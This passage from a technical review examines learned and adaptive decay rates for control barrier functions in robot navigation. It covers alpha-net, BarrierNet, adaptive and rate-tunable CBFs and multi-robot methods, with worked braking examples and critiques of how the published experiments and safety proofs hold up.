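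The alpha-net is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Because its inputs don't change during a run, it needs to run only once, and the filter then takes no more computation than one with hand-tuned rates. But somebody must therefore supply e before the robot moves, and a robot that discovers obstacles on the way has no such vector. *Learned Control Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Vo, 2026) replaces e with recent scans from a laser range sensor, so the network can revise the rate as the robot drives.

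The goal is also missing from e. It was at the same point in all the one-obstacle tests of the double integrator described below. If a user moved the goal, the network would output the same rates as before, whether or not they suited the new route.

### Keeping each rate above its floor

The raw output of a network can be any number, but the theorem for exponential CBFs applies only if the rates are positive and large enough for the starting state. For the car that started 4 m from the wall, p = 1 was too small. In simulations reported in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024), robots with low fixed rates sometimes started too fast to meet this condition and collided.

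The alpha-net rules this out in its last layer. If zᵢ is the raw output for rate i and ε is a small positive number, the layer computes

- bᵢ = max(−ν̇ᵢ₋₁(x₀)/νᵢ₋₁(x₀), ε)
- pᵢ = max(zᵢ, bᵢ).

The theorem sets the floor bᵢ, and training cannot lower it. The network can set any rate above the floor, but if its raw output zᵢ is below bᵢ, the layer returns bᵢ. The rate then no longer depends on zᵢ, so the gradient through zᵢ is zero. Ma and colleagues initialise the weights with positive numbers, which probably helps the raw outputs start above their floors, where training can adjust them.

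For example, a robot with acceleration as its input might be 3 m to the left of the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m, moving straight towards the centre at 2 m/s. Then h = 3² − 1 = 8 and ḣ = −2 × 3 × 2 = −12, so p₁ must be at least 12/8 = 1.5 per second. If h were the distance to the obstacle, as in the example of the car and the wall, the same 2 m gap and speed would give a floor of 1 per second. The floor therefore depends on the formula for h as well as on the motion. If the robot starts at rest, ḣ = 0 and any rate of at least ε is enough.

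The floor for the second rate, −ν̇₁/ν₁, is harder to interpret because ν̇₁ contains ḧ, which depends on the input. Ma and colleagues write the floor as a function of the starting state alone and do not say which input they use. The choice of input seems to matter. With p₁ = 2, the robot in the example has ν₁ = 4 and ν̇₁ = −16 − 6a, where a is its acceleration towards the obstacle. The floor for p₂ is 4 per second if a = 0 but 1 per second if the robot brakes at 2 m/s².

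The derivation by Ames and colleagues resolves the difficulty. The inequality p₂ ≥ −ν̇₁/ν₁ is a rearrangement of ν₂ ≥ 0, which the filter already enforces from the first instant. If p₂ = 1, the filter requires a ≤ −2, and at a = −2 the floor is exactly 1. If p₂ = 0.1, the filter requires a ≤ −2.6, which lowers the floor to 0.1. As long as the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires, every positive p₂ satisfies its own floor. For relative degree 2, only p₁ needs to be checked before the run.

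Computing the second floor with the nominal command instead would also be safe, but stricter than necessary, because it would exclude every p₂ for which the filter has to intervene at the first instant.

With relative degree 4, the input appears only in the floor for p₄, and the first three floors have to hold in advance. The floor for p₂ also depends on the network's choice of p₁, because ν₁ contains p₁, so a program has to compute the rates in order. The table continues the example with a robot whose input is the fourth derivative of its position. Its position and velocity are the same as before, and its acceleration is zero.

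| p₁ (per second) | ν₁ at the start | ν̇₁ at the start | Smallest valid p₂ (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −10 | none |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | −11.2 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | −16 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | −28 | 2.3 |

When p₁ is exactly at its floor, ν₁ is zero and the formula for the next floor divides by zero. No choice of p₂ can then stop ν₂ = −10 + p₂ × 0 from being negative. Xiao and Belta pointed out the same problem one link earlier in the chain, for a machine on the edge of the safe set and moving outwards. The last layer of the alpha-net returns this value of p₁ whenever the raw output is too low, and the proof by Ma and colleagues does not cover this case. A margin above each floor would avoid the division by zero, but a thin margin makes the next rate very large, as the row for 1.6 shows. For relative degree 2 the problem is harmless, because the filter can raise ν̇₁ to zero through the input.

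### What the theorem assumes

Ma and colleagues prove that, with rates built this way, h is an exponential CBF and the safe set is forward invariant. The floors make every function in the chain nonnegative at the start, and the functions stay nonnegative by the usual link-by-link argument for exponential CBFs.

The p₁ chosen at the start stays high enough for the whole run, even though its floor is −ḣ/h and h shrinks as the robot approaches the obstacle. ν₁ = ḣ + p₁h stays at zero or above throughout, which means p₁ ≥ −ḣ/h wherever h is positive. In the example, a robot that starts with p₁ = 2 never reaches a state that requires more than 2.

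The result depends on several conditions:

- The equation of motion is exact.
- The function h describes the real obstacle, which does not move, and the input affects the r-th derivative of h wherever the robot goes. For the robots in these experiments, that effect vanishes only at the obstacle's centre.
- The robot starts outside the obstacle, with h greater than zero.
- The rates are at or above their floors and stay constant. If p₁ changed during the run, ν̇₁ would gain an extra term, which the filter's constraint does not contain.
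- The filter finds an acceptable command at every instant and the robot carries it out exactly. A single obstacle and unlimited inputs are enough to ensure that such a command exists.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Parwana and Panagou (2023) say that this kind of offline learning does not consider feasibility, and point out that several barrier conditions can conflict even if the inputs are unlimited.

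The theorem does not require a well-trained network or a particular distribution of training environments. If its conditions hold, it guarantees safety for obstacles far outside the training distribution as well as for those within it. It does not guarantee good performance, since the network's output for an unfamiliar obstacle may be valid but poor.

Moon and colleagues emphasise that, for given rates, the filter protects only the part of the safe set where ν₁ is also at least zero. The alpha-net avoids this restriction for relative degree 2 by fixing the rates according to the starting state, so that each starting state outside the obstacle is in the set its rates protect. The guarantee applies to the run that begins there. If a gust of wind suddenly doubled the robot's speed, the old rates might be too low for the new state, and the network would have to set new ones.

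An ordinary CBF needs one class-K function that works from every state in the safe set. Parwana and Panagou define a rate-tunable CBF, whose class-K function can have different parameters for each starting state, and these parameters can keep changing over time. A method that chooses parameters from the starting state and then holds them constant is a special case of this definition.

### Performance against a controller trained for one obstacle

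Ma and colleagues tested the alpha-net on two simulated robots that move in a plane. The double integrator has acceleration as its input, four state variables and relative degree 2. The quadruple integrator has the fourth derivative of position as its input, eight state variables and relative degree 4. Kim and colleagues note that a more realistic system, a full quadrotor model, also has relative degree 4 when avoiding an obstacle in the horizontal plane.

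For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a separate alpha-net on each test obstacle alone. They report results for two test obstacles per robot, drawn at random in the same way as the training obstacles.

| Robot and obstacle | Loss of the general alpha-net | Loss of the alpha-net trained on that obstacle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, first obstacle | 26.88 | 26.41 | 1.8% |
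| Double integrator, second obstacle | 25.88 | 25.86 | 0.1% |
| Quadruple integrator, first obstacle | 28.35 | 26.71 | 6.1% |
| Quadruple integrator, second obstacle | 35.36 | 35.03 | 0.9% |

The general network comes close to the specialised ones in all four cases, and its commands over time look similar to theirs. Ma and colleagues call the specialised result the optimal performance solution. It is the best their training found for that obstacle with the same fixed nominal controller, and other rates might do better.

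These percentages also make the differences look smaller than they are. A robot that starts away from the goal accumulates loss on the way there even if the plane is empty, and no decay rate can remove that loss. The detour around the obstacle accounts for only some of the roughly 26 units, and the share that depends on the rates is smaller still. Without the loss for an empty plane, readers can't tell how much of the avoidable loss the network eliminated.

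### Performance against random rates

A larger test compares the alpha-net with valid rates drawn at random. It covers 200 runs for each of three scenarios, split into four groups of 50. The table gives the mean loss and the standard deviation, which Ma and colleagues calculated from the four groups.

| Scenario | Random valid rates | Alpha-net | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, one obstacle | 26.88 ± 0.73 | 26.68 ± 0.60 | 0.8% |
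| Quadruple integrator, one obstacle | 34.30 ± 1.11 | 32.22 ± 0.88 | 6.1% |
| Double integrator, two obstacles | 62.26 ± 2.27 | 40.63 ± 3.68 | 34.8% |

In the first scenario, the difference of 0.21 is much smaller than the variation between groups, so the test gives no good evidence that learning helped. This result also weakens the earlier comparison for this robot, in which the general alpha-net nearly matched the specialised ones. If random rates do about as well on average, most valid rates may be nearly as good as the best, and we can infer little from the near match about what the network has learned. The published averages can't reveal a small gain, but a run-by-run comparison on identical obstacles and starting states might.

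The quadruple integrator provides better evidence. The difference of 2.08 is almost twice the larger standard deviation, and good rates can help more here because four of them interact. The size of the gain is uncertain because there are only four groups.

The comparison with random rates also depends on how the rates were drawn, which Ma and colleagues do not specify. The theorem sets a lower limit for each rate but no upper one, so a wide range would include many extreme values and make the baseline weak. Random rates can do worse than the alpha-net simply because they are bad for every obstacle. A stronger baseline would be a single set of rates trained on all 3,000 runs without any information about the obstacle. If the alpha-net outperformed that baseline, the gain would have to come from adapting to the environment.

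### The two ablations

In another experiment on the quadruple integrator, Ma and colleagues trained an alpha-net on a single fixed obstacle and then tested it on a new one. Its loss was 36.79, compared with 30.26 for the network trained on many obstacles. They conclude that the network needs the obstacle information, e, as an input. The result shows that training on one obstacle is not enough, but the better network had both more varied training and e as an input. A network trained on many obstacles without e might have closed part of the gap.

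In the other ablation, they multiplied the learned rates by a constant to see whether uniformly higher or lower rates would be better.

| Rates | Loss |
|---|---|
| Learned rates × 0.5 | 37.85 |
| Learned rates | 33.90 |
| Learned rates × 3 | 65.90 |

The learned rates were better than both alternatives, so training had not simply pushed them as high or as low as possible. Tripling all four rates nearly doubled the loss. This is a larger change than it sounds, because it multiplies the coefficient of h in the constraint by 81. In the car example, a higher rate always meant a faster trip, but the car only had to stop before a wall. A robot that has to go around an obstacle gets close to it before the filter acts if the rates are very high, and the filter then has to command a violent turn. The nominal controller must afterwards undo the resulting sideways motion, which is probably why the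 robot took so long to settle at the goal.

Ma and colleagues describe the scaled rates as valid. For the halved rates, this is true only if the original values were far enough above their floors. For example, p₁ must have been at least twice its floor before scaling. Each ablation gives one loss per setting, and Ma and colleagues illustrate them with single trajectories, so these results don't show how often the same ranking would hold.

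### Two obstacles

Most of the environments described so far are new only in that the network had not seen their particular obstacles, which were drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the training obstacles. The test with two obstacles falls outside the training distribution, because every training run contained exactly one.

To handle two obstacles, Ma and colleagues ran the same alpha-net once for each, without retraining it, using that obstacle's own vector. They then gave the filter one constraint per obstacle, each with its own rates. The rates for one obstacle therefore don't depend on the other. The method needs no new inputs when the number of obstacles changes, but it can't account for a narrow gap between obstacles.

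Learning made the largest difference here. Adding a second obstacle raised the mean loss from 26.88 to 62.26 with random rates, but only from 26.68 to 40.63 with the alpha-net. The alpha-net's advantage with two obstacles is clear, given 200 runs and a difference almost six times the larger standard deviation. One plausible reason is that unsuitable rates do more damage when there are two constraints, for example by keeping the robot out of a gap it could safely use. A detour around a single obstacle adds little to the loss if it is short.

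The alpha-net's own performance also got worse, by about half. Some of that is unavoidable, since two obstacles block more of the plane than one, but Ma and colleagues did not train a network on pairs of obstacles, so it is unclear how much. The two runs they show in detail had losses of 28.11 and 23.96, compared with 32.50 and 35.51 for random rates. Both are far below the alpha-net's average of 40.63, so other runs must have had considerably higher losses. Robots could have taken long detours or got stuck behind the obstacles in those runs, but the averages do not distinguish between these.

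No test covers other kinds of shift, such as an obstacle much larger than any in training, a higher starting speed or a new goal. Kim and colleagues argue that methods that learn to tune CBF parameters have limited means of detecting unfamiliar situations and rejecting overconfident choices, and this criticism applies here.

### What the loss leaves out

These figures do not measure safety, because the loss is a distance to the goal, and a robot that drove straight through the obstacle would score better than one that went around it. Ma and colleagues do not report collisions, smallest distances to the obstacle or how often the filter had no solution. This omission is minor for a single obstacle, because the theorem covers that case and a simulation with unlimited inputs meets its conditions, apart from the finite time step and the problem with p₁ at its floor. The omission matters more for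 two obstacles, because the theorem does not show that some input always satisfies both constraints.

Kim and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with limited acceleration and turning rate, and compared fixed high decay rates with fixed low ones over 100 runs each. Which rates looked better depended on the measure. In runs that reached the goal, the robot took 10.3 seconds on average with high rates and 31.1 seconds with low rates. But 39% of the high-rate runs ended in a collision or with a filter that had no solution, compared with none of the low-rate runs. The theorem behind the alpha-net's guarantee does not cover these failures, because the robot's actuators are limited, and a loss based only on progress towards the goal could have missed them.

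## Decay rates that change during the motion

The alpha-net of Ma and colleagues sets its decay rates before the robot moves and keeps them fixed for the whole run. *BarrierNet*, by Xiao and colleagues, recalculates the rates at every control step from current observations.

Parwana and Panagou show why changing the decay rate during the motion can help. At relative degree one, the rate determines how large a correction the filter makes. For a given safe command that a designer wants, some rate brings the filter's output as close to it as possible, and that rate depends on the whole state, not only on h. A robot in front of an obstacle and a robot beside it can be equally far away and still need different rates, but a fixed class-K function gives both the same limit on how fast h may fall. However, changing the rate can add a term to the safety condition, and BarrierNet's navigation experiments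 leave that term out.

### BarrierNet's constraint and theorem

Let z be the network's input, for example the robot's state, its destination and the position and speed of an obstacle. BarrierNet multiplies each class-K function in the high-order chain by a rate that depends on z:

- ψ₀ = h
- ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ(z)αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to the relative degree m.

The final layer of the network is a quadratic program that minimises ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu, subject to ψ_m ≥ 0 for every obstacle and to the input limits. The earlier layers output H, F and the decay rates, and −H⁻¹F acts as the nominal command.

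Ma and colleagues train on whole simulated trajectories, whereas BarrierNet learns by imitation. Another controller, which may be too slow for real-time use, generates example trajectories, and the loss measures how far the network's command is from the example command in each state. The gradient passes through one quadratic program at a time, so training needs no rollouts. The examples also determine what counts as good behaviour, so if they keep well clear of obstacles, BarrierNet learns to do the same.

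By the safety theorem, the controller keeps the system safe if every pᵢ is a Lipschitz continuous function of z. Xiao and colleagues suggest smooth activation functions, such as sigmoids, to meet this condition. Their proof applies the ordinary high-order theorem link by link, so that theorem's conditions must still hold. The alpha-net's last layer enforces the condition on the starting state, but BarrierNet only keeps the rates positive, so someone has to check the starting state separately. The ordinary theorem also assumes that the class-K functions stay the same during the motion, but here they change.

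### The test with larger obstacles

Xiao and colleagues tested BarrierNet on a simulated wheeled robot that turns and accelerates to get past a round obstacle. The barrier function is the usual one for an obstacle of radius R and has relative degree 2. A conventional CBF controller generated 100 training trajectories to different destinations, all with R = 6 m. They compared BarrierNet with baselines including a network with no filter and a network followed by a filter with fixed rates.

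With the obstacle at its training radius, the plain network drove the robot into it. Both filtered controllers avoided it, but BarrierNet followed the example trajectory closely, while the fixed filter caused sudden jumps in the commands near the obstacle and a wider detour. Xiao and colleagues then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. The plain network drove the same path and collided again. Both filtered controllers avoided the obstacle at every size, and BarrierNet's paths stayed closer to the example.

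The larger obstacles lie outside the training distribution, so the test does cover a new environment. But the network could not adapt the decay rates to the new radius, because its input contained only the robot's state and destination. The radius entered the controller through the formula for h, which the fixed filter also uses. The test therefore shows that a known barrier function carries over to a larger obstacle, and that rates learned at 6 m remained usable there.

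BarrierNet's advantage over the fixed filter is also hard to measure. Xiao and colleagues plot the trajectories but do not report average objective values. They suggest the fixed filter took a wide path because its barrier conditions were poorly chosen and became active too early. Better fixed rates might have closed some of the gap. In another test, a robot moving in three dimensions had to avoid a rounded cube. BarrierNet avoided it and the plain network did not, although BarrierNet reproduced the example commands less accurately than it had in two dimensions.

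### Changing rates at relative degree one

Changing the rate causes little trouble if the input appears in the first derivative of h. The filter then enforces ḣ ≥ −p(t)h, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ p(s) ds).

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the integral is finite. The rate can therefore rise, fall or jump between 1 and 3 per second without h reaching zero. A rate of zero is also safe, since h then can't fall.

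The only danger is a rate that grows without limit. For example, if p(t) = 1/(T − t), the bound becomes h(0)(1 − t/T), which reaches zero at time T. An upper limit on the network's output prevents this.

A jump in the decay rate can make the control input jump too. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, state the invariance theorem for inputs that are Lipschitz continuous in the state but only piecewise continuous in time, so the input may jump at isolated moments, such as when a controller updates its rate.

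### The missing derivative at relative degree two

At relative degree 2, p₁ appears inside a function that the filter has to differentiate. With linear class-K functions, ν₁ = ḣ + p₁h, so the product rule gives

ν̇₁ = ḧ + p₁ḣ + ṗ₁h,

and the constraint ν̇₁ + p₂ν₁ ≥ 0 becomes

ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + (ṗ₁ + p₁p₂)h ≥ 0.

Xiao and colleagues write the constraint in this form but say that ṗ₁ can be set to zero because the controller works in discrete time, and they do so in both navigation tests. The rate is constant within each control step, but between steps it changes by Δp₁, which immediately changes ν₁ by hΔp₁. Over the run, these changes in ν₁ add up to the integral of the omitted term, ṗ₁h. A shorter control step makes each change smaller but increases their number, so the error remains.

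Without the derivative term, the filter guarantees only that ν̇₁ ≥ −p₂ν₁ + ṗ₁h. If p₁ is rising, the extra term ṗ₁h is positive and the filter is stricter than it needs to be. If p₁ is falling, it is negative and can push ν₁ below zero, in which case the proof no longer rules out h becoming negative too.

In the example of the car and the wall, this can cause a collision. Suppose the car is 1 m from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, with both rates at 3 per second. Then ν₁ = −2 + 3 = 1, so the car is in the set that the filter protects. At this moment the network lowers both rates to 1, and ν₁ becomes −2 + 1 = −1.

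If the filter holds the constraint with equality and omits ṗ₁, the motion satisfies ḧ + 2ḣ + h = 0, with h = 1 and ḣ = −2 at the start. The solution is

h(t) = (1 − t)e^(−t),

which reaches zero after one second. The car hits the wall at 0.37 m/s.

| Time after the change | Distance if both rates stay at 3 | Distance if both rates drop to 1 | Braking if both rates drop to 1 | Distance with constant braking at 2 m/s² |
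|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 3.0 m/s² | 1.00 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.59 m | 0.58 m | 2.1 m/s² | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.33 m | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s² | 0.25 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.18 m | 0.12 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0.06 m |
| 1 s | 0.10 m | 0 m, at 0.37 m/s | 0.7 m/s² | 0 m, at rest |

The car fails to stop in time because the filter eases off the brakes too soon, not because the brakes are too weak. Constant braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped the car just as it reached the wall, and the filter commands more than that for the first 0.3 seconds. The failure would also be hard to notice as it begins, because the filter commands 3 m/s² immediately before and after the rates drop.

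The collision requires both rates to drop. Without the ṗ₁ term, the constraint depends only on the sum and product of the rates, so swapping p₁ and p₂ doesn't change it. If either rate alone had fallen to 1, the distance would have followed (e^(−t) + e^(−3t))/2, which never reaches zero.

Lipschitz continuity does not prevent this failure. If the rates fell linearly from 3 to 1 over a hundredth of a second, they would be Lipschitz continuous in time and the car would still hit the wall. BarrierNet's theorem requires only that the rates be Lipschitz continuous functions of z. Since z can jump, for example when a sensor detects a new obstacle or a user changes the destination, the rates can satisfy this condition without being continuous in time.

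One of the two ways to exclude the counterexample is to make p₁ differentiable in time and keep ṗ₁ in the constraint. For a general relative degree m, pᵢ must be differentiable m − i times, and all those derivatives enter the constraint. The last rate, p_m, does not have to be differentiable and may jump. Moon and colleagues note that a fixed class-K function must similarly be differentiable when the relative degree is 2, because the chain differentiates it.

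The derivative would have greatly changed how the car brakes. If p₁ fell from 3 to 1 over a tenth of a second, ṗ₁ would be −20, and the full constraint would initially require 23 m/s² of braking. The car would lose nearly all its speed while p₁ was falling. Few cars can brake that hard, so a controller must also limit how fast p₁ falls.

The other way is to hold the rates constant between updates and check the starting condition at each update. Each interval between updates is then a new run, so the theorem for fixed rates applies. At 1 m and 2 m/s, for example, p₁ must be at least 2 per second, so the controller would reject the value of 1.

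In BarrierNet's robot tests, the decay rates varied as the robot moved, and the robot stayed clear of the obstacle. But the theorem does not explain that outcome, because the filter enforced a different constraint from the one in the proof. This problem does not arise in BarrierNet's traffic-merging test, because the barrier there has relative degree one.

### Rates with dynamics of their own

An earlier method had already kept the derivative. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat the rates as additional state variables with inputs of their own. For relative degree 2, they set ṗ₁ = w and let the quadratic program choose w and p₂ together with the command u. With linear class-K functions, the constraint is

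ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + (w + p₁p₂)h ≥ 0.

To keep p₁ from becoming negative, they make it a barrier function for its own dynamics. In their cruise-control example, this adds the constraint w ≥ −p₁, so p₁ can fall no faster than e^(−t). A drop from 3 to 1 would take at least 1.1 seconds, during which the filter would account for the change. At higher relative degrees, pᵢ needs a chain of m − i integrators and a high-order barrier condition to keep it at or above zero.

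Xiao, Belta and Cassandras's invariance theorem requires non-negative rates, a starting state that meets the usual condition, and Lipschitz continuous inputs for both the machine and the rates. They also prove that suitable varying rates exist for every motion that keeps h strictly positive, which isn't true of fixed rates. However, they acknowledge that a program solving for one instant at a time usually can't be relied on to find those rates.

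Xiao, Belta and Cassandras limit how fast p₁ may fall but not how fast it may rise, so the program can raise p₁ instead of braking. With the car at 1 m and 2 m/s and both rates at 3, the constraint is u ≤ w − 3. If the program picks w = 3, the car doesn't have to brake. If the program kept doing this, the car would continue at 2 m/s and p₁ would have to stay above 2/h, which becomes infinite after half a second, exactly when the car reaches the wall. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety beyond that point. They therefore add a heavily weighted penalty that pulls the rates back towards small target values.

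They tested the method on a simulated car with the same starting speed and gap as in Xiao and Belta's 2019 simulation. Once the safety constraint became active, the maximum braking fell steadily from 0.37 to 0.2 times gravity, as it might if the tyres began to slip. The quadratic program soon had no solution with fixed rates, but with adaptive rates it had one throughout, and each solve took less than a hundredth of a second. The adaptive program takes longer to solve than the ordinary filter because it has 2m − 1 more variables.

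In the rate-tunable CBFs of Parwana and Panagou, the designer writes an update law for the rates in advance, and the quadratic program optimises only the command u. The law may depend on the state. For relative degree 2, the constraint contains ṗ₁ and p₂, and the law specifies their derivatives, p̈₁ and ṗ₂, so ṗ₁ is already known when the filter runs. The adaptive method has to choose ṗ₁ at the same time as u.

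The theory requires the update law to be locally Lipschitz continuous and to keep the rates and their derivatives in a closed and bounded set. The bound rules out the runaway rate in the previous example, and including ṗ₁ in the constraint prevents the collision in the table. Parwana and Panagou prove that, if every safe trajectory stays in a bounded region, a set of safety requirements can be maintained if and only if some input satisfies all the corresponding rate-tunable conditions at all times. Like the result for adaptive CBFs, the theorem does not provide a suitable update law.

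Parwana and Panagou's practical algorithm works in discrete time. At each step, it predicts the next state from the current command and computes the smallest valid p₁ there, −ḣ/h. It multiplies this minimum by a factor of at least one to provide a margin, then chooses the larger of the result and the designer's preferred rate. It then computes the derivative that will bring the rate to the chosen value by the next step. If h approaches zero while the robot is still closing in, the minimum grows without limit, and they count the run as a failure.

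In one simulation, a car approached a slower vehicle that was itself slowing down. The filter with fixed rates stopped having a solution before the 50-second run ended, while the adaptive version stayed feasible and kept the required 10 m gap. Only the rate p₂ changed, rising as the car neared its braking limit and later returning to its usual 0.7 per second. Since the method does not use the derivative of p₂, this simulation supports adaptation in general but does not test the part of the theory that deals with ṗ₁.

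### Learned rates that keep the derivative

Designing dynamics for each rate takes work, and Xiao and colleagues present BarrierNet as a way to avoid it. The more recent *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restores each rate's derivative while still letting a network choose the rates. It treats each rate as a differentiable function of the state, so automatic differentiation can compute how the rate changes as the robot moves.

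A complication arises if p₁ depends on a variable that the input changes directly, such as speed. Then ṗ₁ contains u, and the effect of the input on the constraint changes. For the car, the coefficient of u is no longer −1 but

−1 + h ∂p₁/∂v.

At 1 m from the wall, this coefficient is zero if p₁ rises by 1 s⁻¹ for each additional 1 m/s of speed, so the filter can no longer affect the constraint. If p₁ rises more steeply with speed, the coefficient becomes positive, and the car can satisfy the constraint by accelerating. A designer can avoid this by letting p₁ depend on position but not on speed. In BarrierNet's wheeled-robot example, the network took the robot's whole state as input, including speed and heading, so ṗ₁ would have contained both of the robot's control inputs.

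Liu and colleagues point out that the original BarrierNet did not account for this dependence, and their theorem allows for it. The input may enter through the derivatives of the rates, but only in the last function of the chain. At relative degree 2, this holds automatically. At relative degree 3, the constraint contains the second derivative of p₁, so p₁ must not depend on any variable that the input changes directly. The coefficient of u can still be zero under the theorem, in which case a large enough p_m can still satisfy the constraint if the function before the last is strictly positive.

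The method uses three networks. One runs only at the start and sets the initial rates strictly above their floors, which avoids the division by zero that can affect the alpha-net. The other two run at every step and supply the nominal command and the current rates. Liu and colleagues train the networks together on simulated rollouts, so they don't need example commands as BarrierNet does. The tasks include both deadlines and obstacles, such as reaching one region within five seconds while always avoiding another. To enforce a deadline, they add a term to the barrier function that shrinks over time, so that the region where the function is positive closes in on the target.

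An earlier version of the method chose the rates from the starting state and kept them constant, as the alpha-net does. In simulations of a robot moving in a plane, the new version outperformed controllers with fixed or non-adaptive parameters, including when the input limits were tight. Several parts of the method changed between versions, and the new training objective also rewards keeping the quadratic program solvable, so the improvement can't be attributed to the changing rates alone.

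Other parameters of the filter can vary in the same way. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) concerns robots that know their own state only approximately. It replaces two constant tuning parameters in an existing type of robust CBF with functions of the estimated state, and proves a safety result for barriers that change over time.

### Rates for teams of robots

Another limitation of BarrierNet, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the number of safety constraints must be fixed before training. A robot in a team meets a changing number of neighbours, and a network with a fixed list of inputs can't easily handle an extra neighbour.

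Graph neural networks solve this problem. Each robot and obstacle is a node in a graph, and each robot is connected to everything within its sensing range. The same small network processes every connection, using information such as relative distance, and its outputs are summed. The sum has the same dimension however many neighbours there are, and their order doesn't affect it. Another small network converts the sum into parameters for the robot's filter. Each robot can do this without a central computer.

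Gao, Yang and Prorok took this approach in *Online Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Agent Navigation* (2023), using reinforcement learning to train the network. Sharma, Mehr and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Differentiable and Safe Multi-Robot Control for Generalization to Novel Environments*, instead train it by differentiating through the safety filter, and also give it a vector that describes the environment, as Ma and colleagues do. The network outputs two positive numbers, η and ξ, for each robot, which define the class-K function

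α(h) = ηh^ξ.

It therefore learns the shape of the function as well as the rate. A robot uses the same two numbers for all its neighbours and obstacles, but the numbers change as it moves. The constraints contain only the first derivative of h, so the missing-derivative problem does not arise.

In their motivating example, Sharma and colleagues tuned a fixed class-K function for four robots among four obstacles. When they added two obstacles, two of the robots got stuck. With the learned functions, all four reached their goals. One robot's class-K function changed partway through the run, which let the robot pass between two obstacles.

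They trained the networks for four robots and then copied the learned parameters to four more, which had random starting points and goals. All eight robots reached their goals without colliding, both in an environment with rectangular obstacles and in one with round and square obstacles. The training distribution did not include groups of eight robots, but the graph structure lets the parameters transfer without retraining.

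A larger comparison covered 100 configurations, with teams of 4, 8, 12 and 16 robots. Sharma and colleagues varied the positions and shapes of the obstacles and scored each controller by its success rate weighted by path length. Under this measure, a failed run scores zero and a successful run scores less if its route is longer. The learned functions scored higher than fixed ones, and their scores varied less between configurations.

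This is good evidence that the learned functions transfer better than settings tuned for one place, but the baseline limits what we can conclude about adaptation. Sharma and colleagues chose the fixed functions by a grid search in a single environment and did not test a fixed function tuned over many environments, which might also have transferred better. The new shapes may also be less novel than they look, because Sharma and colleagues propose representing any obstacle that isn't round by the smallest disc that encloses it. The filter then treats a square obstacle as a larger disc.

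A slack variable weakens the filter's safety guarantee. Sharma and colleagues argue that keeping η and ξ positive preserves the invariance guarantee of an ordinary CBF, but they also include slack so that the filter always has a solution. Any positive slack permits h to fall faster than the class-K function allows, so the robot can leave the safe set if h is already near zero. Training penalises slack but does not rule it out. The score combines collisions, stuck robots and long routes in one number, so it does not show how often safety was lost.

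Parwana and Panagou adjust the rates in a robot team without training. Each robot gives every neighbour a trust score between −1 and 1, based on how much room the neighbour's motion leaves for satisfying the barrier condition and whether it is heading more directly towards the robot than expected. A positive score raises the rate for that neighbour, so the robot will pass closer to it, and a negative score lowers the rate. Sharma and colleagues' network gives a robot one class-K function for all its neighbours, whereas this rule can treat a cooperative neighbour differently from one on a collision course. The rule assumes that every robot knows the others' exact positions and velocities.

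## Limited actuators and several obstacles

The safety theorems for barrier functions apply only while the filter's problem is feasible, meaning that at least one command the actuators can deliver satisfies every barrier condition at once. Feasibility is rarely in doubt with a single obstacle and unlimited inputs. But real brakes have limits, and two obstacles can impose conditions that no single command satisfies. A controller with a correct proof can therefore reach a state in which its quadratic program has no solution and the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

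### Brakes that are too weak

For the car approaching a wall at speed v with both rates equal to p, the filter's hardest braking is pv/e (with e ≈ 2.72), or 5.5 m/s² at 5 m/s and p = 3 per second. If the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², the filter runs out of solutions partway through the stop. For brakes with a limit of b, the rate must satisfy

p ≤ eb/v.

| Car at 5 m/s | Dry road, 5 m/s² of braking | Slippery road, 2 m/s² of braking |
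|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible stopping distance | 2.5 m | 6.25 m |
| Largest usable p | 2.7 per second | 1.1 per second |
| Distance at which the filter starts braking at that rate | 3.7 m | 9.2 m |

So a rate of 2.5 that worked throughout training on dry roads would fail on a slippery one. The alpha-net of Ma and colleagues would output the same rate on both roads, because its environment vector describes only the obstacle.

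The car can sometimes avoid a crash even after the filter becomes infeasible. With p = 3 on the dry road, the filter becomes infeasible 0.2 seconds after it starts braking, when the car is 2.35 m from the wall and moving at 4.4 m/s. Software that then switches to full braking would still avoid the wall, because the car can stop in 1.9 m. On the slippery road, this fallback comes too late, because the filter starts braking 3.3 m from the wall, when the car already needs 6.25 m to stop. The car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

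A filter with two equal rates also leaves some of the available braking unused. Its braking demand rises and then falls, whereas the shortest stop uses full braking throughout. On the slippery road, a car moving at 5 m/s can stop in 6.25 m, but no value of p keeps the demand within 2 m/s² if the car is less than 8.4 m from the wall.

### Feasible now but not later

Suppose the car on the slippery road is 5 m from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s and with p = 3. The constraint is u ≤ 45 − 30 = 15, so the filter has many solutions and does not change the nominal command, but the car can no longer stop in time. Feasibility at one instant therefore does not guarantee safety. The safety theorem needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter has a solution now and the machine carries it out, the filter will have one at every later step. Parwana and Panagou call this persistent feasibility,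 and note that good parameters can provide it but are hard to find.

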